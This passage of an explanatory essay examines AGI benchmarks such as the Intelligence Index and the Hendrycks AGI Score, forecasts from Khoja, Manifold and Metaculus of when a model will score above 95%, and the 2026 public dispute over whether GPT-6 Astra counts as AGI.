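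The open-ended scale doesn't correct for errors in answer keys, since the published formula has no term for them. If 5% of the answers in the key for the ARC-AGI example were wrong, a perfect model would score 95%. Without other evidence, the formula would convert that score to a capability of about 159, however capable the model really was. Estimating its capability more accurately would require results from harder, better-checked benchmarks.

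### Whether an index that keeps changing can reach its maximum

No rule prevents a model from scoring 100% on the Intelligence Index, but the way Artificial Analysis maintains it makes this unlikely. Suppose an index has ten tests. The best model scores 30% on each test when it is new, and the publisher retires the test once the best score reaches 90%. If scores rise steadily and the publisher replaces tests at regular intervals, the top total will stay at around 60%, even as models keep improving.

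Models could still reach the maximum by improving faster than the publisher can replace the tests. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 100% in less than nine months, though a more favourable setup helped. In the same period, Artificial Analysis released four versions of its index with new or replacement tests. To score 100%, a model would have to master every test between two revisions, and none of the tests could contain errors that made full marks impossible.

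The publisher may also run out of tests that are hard for AI but passable for an educated adult. It could then keep scores low only by asking questions that most people would fail, and some of its research-level science problems are already that hard. A system that scored 60% on such an index might already be well beyond human level, so the score would no longer mean that it was 60% of the way there.

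A composite with frozen tests has a fixed maximum, which models can eventually reach if the answer keys are correct. It also allows direct comparisons between a model from 2025 and one from 2030. But contamination becomes more likely as the questions age, and companies have years to train for the format. A score of 100% soon after the test's release is therefore better evidence of ability than the same score five years later.

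The AGI Score is partly frozen, because Hendrycks and colleagues fixed the abilities and many of the pass marks but let graders use better tests as they appear. If graders choose harder tests every year, the maximum score will keep getting harder to reach, as it does on the Intelligence Index. Graders could prevent this by keeping the human standard fixed when they replace questions. For example, if a group of educated adults averages 85% on the old questions and 75% on the new ones, a pass mark of 80% should drop to about 70%.

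Exam boards make similar adjustments when they write a new exam each year. For the AGI Score, graders would first have to give the existing tests to a suitable group of people.

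## Forecasts of a near-perfect score

Nobody has published an AGI Score for a model newer than GPT-5, so a forecaster has to start from 57% and judge how hard the other 43 points will be to gain. Khoja and Hiscott did this in October 2025 and concluded that AI companies need one research breakthrough and a lot of ordinary engineering.

### The missing abilities, sorted by difficulty

Khoja and Hiscott leave out everything that models already do as well as people, and sort the rest by the size of the advance it needs. The smallest advance is "business-as-usual" research and engineering, the incremental work that companies do all the time. A "standard breakthrough" is about as big as OpenAI's first reasoning models of 2024. A "paradigm shift" changes the whole field, as happened with pretrained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

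| Missing ability | Advance needed | Their main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | Business as usual | Models are improving quickly on spatial puzzles |
| Intuitive physics | Business as usual | General progress tends to raise weak results too |
| Reasoning about pictures | Business as usual | Models can solve the same puzzles in words |
| Hearing and voice | Business as usual | A startup has made better voices than the largest companies |
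| Speed | Business as usual | Companies make models faster and cheaper every year |
| Working memory for images and sound | Business as usual | Models already match people on text |
| Avoiding hallucinations | Business as usual | Claude models hallucinate far less than GPT-5 |
| Long-term memory storage | Standard breakthrough | Models stop learning after training, but researchers have promising ideas |

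Nothing on the list needs a paradigm shift. The case for this is most convincing for hallucinations, because another company had already done much better than OpenAI. It is weakest for intuitive physics, where the best models were barely above chance. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that this ability may need more fundamental advances, and Khoja and Hiscott reply only that large gains from ordinary engineering would not surprise them.

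On memory, they cite the heads of three AI companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called it a key missing ability, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that people want it, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said there were many ideas close to existing methods. These remarks are good evidence that companies are working on memory, but much weaker evidence that one breakthrough will solve it.

### Khoja's odds

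Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will have publicly released a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. These forecasts imply that if there is no such model by the end of 2028, there is a 60% chance of one in the next two years. If the monthly chance stayed constant at the level implied by his first forecast, the chance over those two years would be only about 35%. Khoja evidently expects that if no model has passed 95% by the end of 2028, the best one will be close.

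In a later note, he says the latest models have made him "more confident" in the forecast, but he repeats the same odds, so it is unclear whether he now thinks a high score is more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues, including Khoja, wrote in October 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. Nobody graded a new model in that year, but their forecast was almost certainly right, given how many gaps remained.

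Khoja also forecast an 80% chance that some system would earn at least 8 of the 10 points for long-term memory storage by the end of 2028 (Ren and Khoja, 2025, *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*). A system could exceed 95% with slightly fewer storage points, but only if it were nearly perfect at everything else. If almost any system that exceeds 95% would need at least 8 storage points, his forecasts imply about a 62% chance (0.50 / 0.80) of exceeding 95%, given that a system reaches that storage score.

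These forecasts imply more doubt about the supposedly ordinary work than about the breakthrough. Some of that doubt may be about public release, because Khoja's 50% forecast, unlike the memory forecast, requires it.

### A small betting market

Traders on the prediction site Manifold have bet on the same threshold in the market *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* "By" means "before" in this market, so Khoja's "end of 2028" corresponds to "before 2029".

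| Released before | Manifold, 30 October 2025 | Manifold, 14 December 2025 | Khoja |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 19% | 12% | |
| 2028 | 26% | 19% | |
| 2029 | 35% | 30% | 50% |
| 2030 | 42% | 44% | |
| 2031 | | | 80% |
| 2032 | 60% | 60% | |
| 2035 | 70% | 70% | |

The traders were less optimistic than Khoja. But only about 11 of them were betting, with play money, and the December prices predate the models released in 2026. In a market this small, one person's trade can move a price several points, so the fall in Manifold's prices from October to December does not show that opinion had changed.

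A companion market, *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, had seven traders and some odd prices. One price implied only a 64% chance that a model would score above 45% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, before any model scored above 95% on the AGI Score. The Humanity's Last Exam threshold is much easier to reach, so that price should probably have been far higher.

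The market's rules also require more for a YES than Khoja's forecast does. The researchers who wrote the definition, or a credible third party, must announce the score within six months of the model's release. A model released in September 2026 that deserved 97% would not count if nobody graded it until April 2027. If Khoja's 50% is right and a qualifying model has a 60% chance of being graded in time, the correct market price would be 30%, which is what traders gave. The chance of a timely grade should be higher than 60%, since a model that looked close to 95% would attract graders. The rule therefore probably explains only part of the gap.

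### Finishing eight domains at once

GPT-5 had full marks in two domains, leaving eight. Suppose each of the eight has a 90% chance of reaching full marks by some date. The chance that all eight do is 43% (0.9⁸) if the outcomes are independent, and 90% if they always succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.5, in the bell-curve model used above for people taking many tests, it is about 63%.

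A forecaster can therefore be optimistic about each domain and still doubt that all of them will be finished. If the domains' outcomes are independent, a 50% chance of finishing all eight requires about a 92% chance of finishing each one, and an 80% chance requires about 97%.

The domains are not independent. Better image perception would help with vision, working memory and reasoning about pictures, and a larger training run tends to improve most domains. But long-term memory depends on separate research, and speed can conflict with accuracy when a model needs time to think. If seven domains had a 90% chance of all reaching the required scores and long-term memory storage had an independent 80% chance, the chance of all eight doing so would be 72%.

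### Why 96% is much easier than 100%

The conjunction calculation applies to a score of 100%, but Khoja's threshold is lower. A system graded in whole points can lose 4 points and still meet it with a score of 96%.

A model can be much more likely to score above 95% than to score 100%. Suppose a new model keeps GPT-5's 57 points and has an independent 95% chance of earning each of the other 43. It would have an 11% chance of earning all 43 and a 94% chance of missing at most four, which is enough to score above 95%. The benchmark's points actually come in blocks, such as the 4 for avoiding hallucinations, so the difference would be smaller in practice. Still, a forecast for "above 95%" is little help in predicting when a model will score 100%.

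The allowance also affects whether the memory breakthrough is necessary. If graders accept saved notes as memory, current systems could probably earn 7 or 8 of the storage points, and a system could pass 95% without learning anything in its weights, provided it lost no more than 1 or 2 points elsewhere. If graders reject notes, the breakthrough is necessary. Neither Khoja's forecast nor the Manifold rules specify whether notes count.

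### Extending a line through two scores

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. The score rose by 30 points in those 29 months, or about one point a month. At that rate, it would pass 95% in August 2028, which fits Khoja's forecast well. But this assumes linear growth, which two scores can't establish.

| Curve through 27% and 57% | When it passes 95% |
|---|---|
| Exponential growth | Spring 2027 |
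| Straight line | August 2028 |
| S-shaped (logistic) curve | August 2030 |
| A separate straight line for each domain | Never |

The S-shaped curve slows as it approaches 100% and never reaches it. The result in the last row differs because storage, retrieval and speed did not improve between the two models. If those three stay flat and every other domain rises to full marks, the total stops at 77%.

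None of these curves is a good forecast. Twelve of the 30 points came from adding images and sound, which a company can do only once, and the three domains whose scores stayed flat may have improved without reaching a pass mark. Estimating a trend would require scores for several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and for some of the models since.

### Slow last steps and fast ones

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away and complained of "over-predictions in the industry". Khoja and Hiscott, who cite his forecast, acknowledge that he may not have had their definition of AGI in mind. The best argument for a date that late is that continual learning is still unsolved and that even ordinary engineering can take years when the required score is high.

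Khoja and Hiscott put both MindCube and SPACE in the category "business as usual", which describes the kind of work needed and not how long it takes. MindCube tests whether a model can work out a scene's layout from a few photographs. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the share of wrong answers fell by about a third, from 61.2% to 40.3%. If it kept falling by a third every 15 months, it would not reach the 10% that the pass mark allows until late 2029. The same calculation for SPACE, a set of spatial puzzles, gives spring 2026.

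Scores on ClockBench and ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026, and neither benchmark shows the long, slow approach to the top that the sceptics expect. This is reasonable evidence against part of their argument.

Mathematics moved even faster. In December 2025, Ren and Khoja gave an 85% chance that by the end of 2029 an AI system could write, almost unaided, a number theory paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had discovered while working with Claude. Joint work with a mathematician would not meet Ren and Khoja's "almost unaided" condition, but the Riemann hypothesis is far harder than the problems an ordinary *Annals* paper has to solve.

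Yet some of the most impressive progress of 2026 was in mathematics, which cannot raise the AGI Score because GPT-5 already had full marks there. Nobody measured many of the domains that could raise it. The progress in mathematics makes a ten-year wait for the remaining abilities less plausible, but only by analogy. Khoja's estimate of a 50% chance by the end of 2028 looks reasonable if graders accept saved notes, but rather optimistic otherwise.

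### A countdown that slowed near the end

The AI commentator Alan Thompson has for years published a percentage for progress toward AGI in *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*. He defines AGI as a machine with a body that performs at the level of an average person. Two of the tests are making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and assembling IKEA furniture. Thompson uses his own judgment to decide how much each new development adds to the percentage.

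| Date | Thompson's countdown |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64% |
| December 2024 | 88% |
| End of February 2025 | 90% |
| July 2025 | 94% |
| November 2025 | 96% |
| July 2026 | 98% |

The countdown rose by 24 points in 2024. At that rate, it would have reached 100% in the middle of 2025. Instead it took another 19 months to rise by 10 points.

This pattern is partly due to Thompson's definition, so it is weaker support than it seems for the idea that the last steps are slow. Most of the recent percentage points were for progress in robotics. In July 2026 he noted that Google DeepMind's newest robot model screwed in a light bulb only 36% of the time, so the furniture test had still not been passed. The AGI Score leaves out physical skill, so none of this applies to it. Thompson also has no formula connecting the evidence to his percentage, so nobody else can check whether 98% is too high.

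Earlier in 2026, Greg Brockman of OpenAI gave a similar personal figure, saying he was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He expected AGI within a couple of years. By September he believed OpenAI had reached it.

### Huang, Marcus and the missing grade

Brockman gave this opinion on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that he left it to users to decide whether the model qualified.

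Three days later Jensen Huang of NVIDIA dropped the qualification and wrote on X, "AGI has arrived." The rest of his post was about hardware. He said OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 NVIDIA chips and that 400,000 more were coming, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). NVIDIA had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February.

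TechSpot (2026) noted that this was Huang's second such declaration of the year. In the first, he had at least explained that he meant an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. R&D World reports that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building NVIDIA at zero.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Fortune (2026) reported that he also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang clearly did, but that does not make his claim false.

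In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published the day the model was released, Marcus (2026) accepted that Astra seemed to be a genuine advance. He was pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of the games it played, which he had long argued AI would need. But he wrote that success on ARC-AGI did not prove AGI, and that the key unknown was how robust the new ability was. He expected Astra to do best where answers are easy to check and to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks.

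He made much the same case earlier in 2026, in reply to an essay in *Nature* that claimed AGI already existed. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued that such claims rest on confusing high benchmark scores with flexibility in unfamiliar situations. They cited criteria from Hendrycks and colleagues that current systems do not meet.

Forrester, a research and consulting firm, accused Marcus of helping to write a definition of AGI and then switching to a different standard, a bet on ten tasks, several of which seem closer to tests of superintelligence. In fact, Marcus made the bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024, almost a year before the definition came out. But Forrester is right that the bet sets a different standard, and Astra could fail it and still match a well-educated adult.

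Forrester agreed with Huang that AGI had arrived, using its own August 2025 definition, which requires self-learning, collaboration and tool-building. Astra barely passed on self-learning, because what it learned in a game disappeared when the game ended. Such temporary learning earns no storage points in the AGI Score. Forrester can therefore agree with Hendrycks and colleagues about what Astra does but disagree about whether it is AGI.

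A published grade would settle at least part of the argument. If graders rejected saved notes and Astra retained nothing between sessions, it could score at most 90%. If they accepted notes and gave it 8 of the 10 points for storage, it would probably still lose the 2 points for visual reasoning, since no model had passed the clock-reading test by September. It could then score at most 96%, and only by passing everything else, including many tests on which nobody has published a recent result.

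### Forecasts of other things

Hendrycks and colleagues say that their AGI Score does not directly predict automation, and Ren and Khoja's odds suggest that automation could come before a high score. They gave a 65% chance that by the end of 2027 some company would have a "drop-in" remote worker, an AI agent that joins a firm like a new employee and works alone for weeks. Khoja gave a high score a lower probability, 50%, and a later date, although the remote worker would count even if a company only used it internally.

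This order makes sense because a remote worker can keep notes, search the web and take ten seconds over a mouse click, while an AGI Score of 100% requires passing memory, factual and speed tests under much tighter conditions. Ren and Khoja also gave an 85% chance that hallucinations would be roughly solved by the end of 2028, but they would accept a system that reliably cites sources it finds online as a solution. Such a system could do its job entirely satisfactorily and still lose 4 points for inventing facts when graders switch off its search.

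The forecasting site Metaculus asks about AGI using its own criteria, so its questions don't forecast the AGI Score. In late October 2026, the median forecast for the first "weakly general" AI system was September 2027, with a central range from September 2026 to November 2029. For the first "general" system, the median was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. These forecasts deserve more weight than Manifold's because about 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second.

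The Metaculus answers do not form a single timeline either. The median answer to another question, on how long after weak AGI the first superintelligence will appear, was 28 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, which would put superintelligence ten months before the median date for the first general system. Medians do not strictly add up in this way, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, but the mismatch shows the risk of combining forecasts that use different definitions.

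Common Dreams reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving" and that future models could automate AI research. He gave no test for when it had arrived. A model that fit his description could still lose points on the AGI Score if it failed to compare two drum patterns or reacted slowly to a blue flash.
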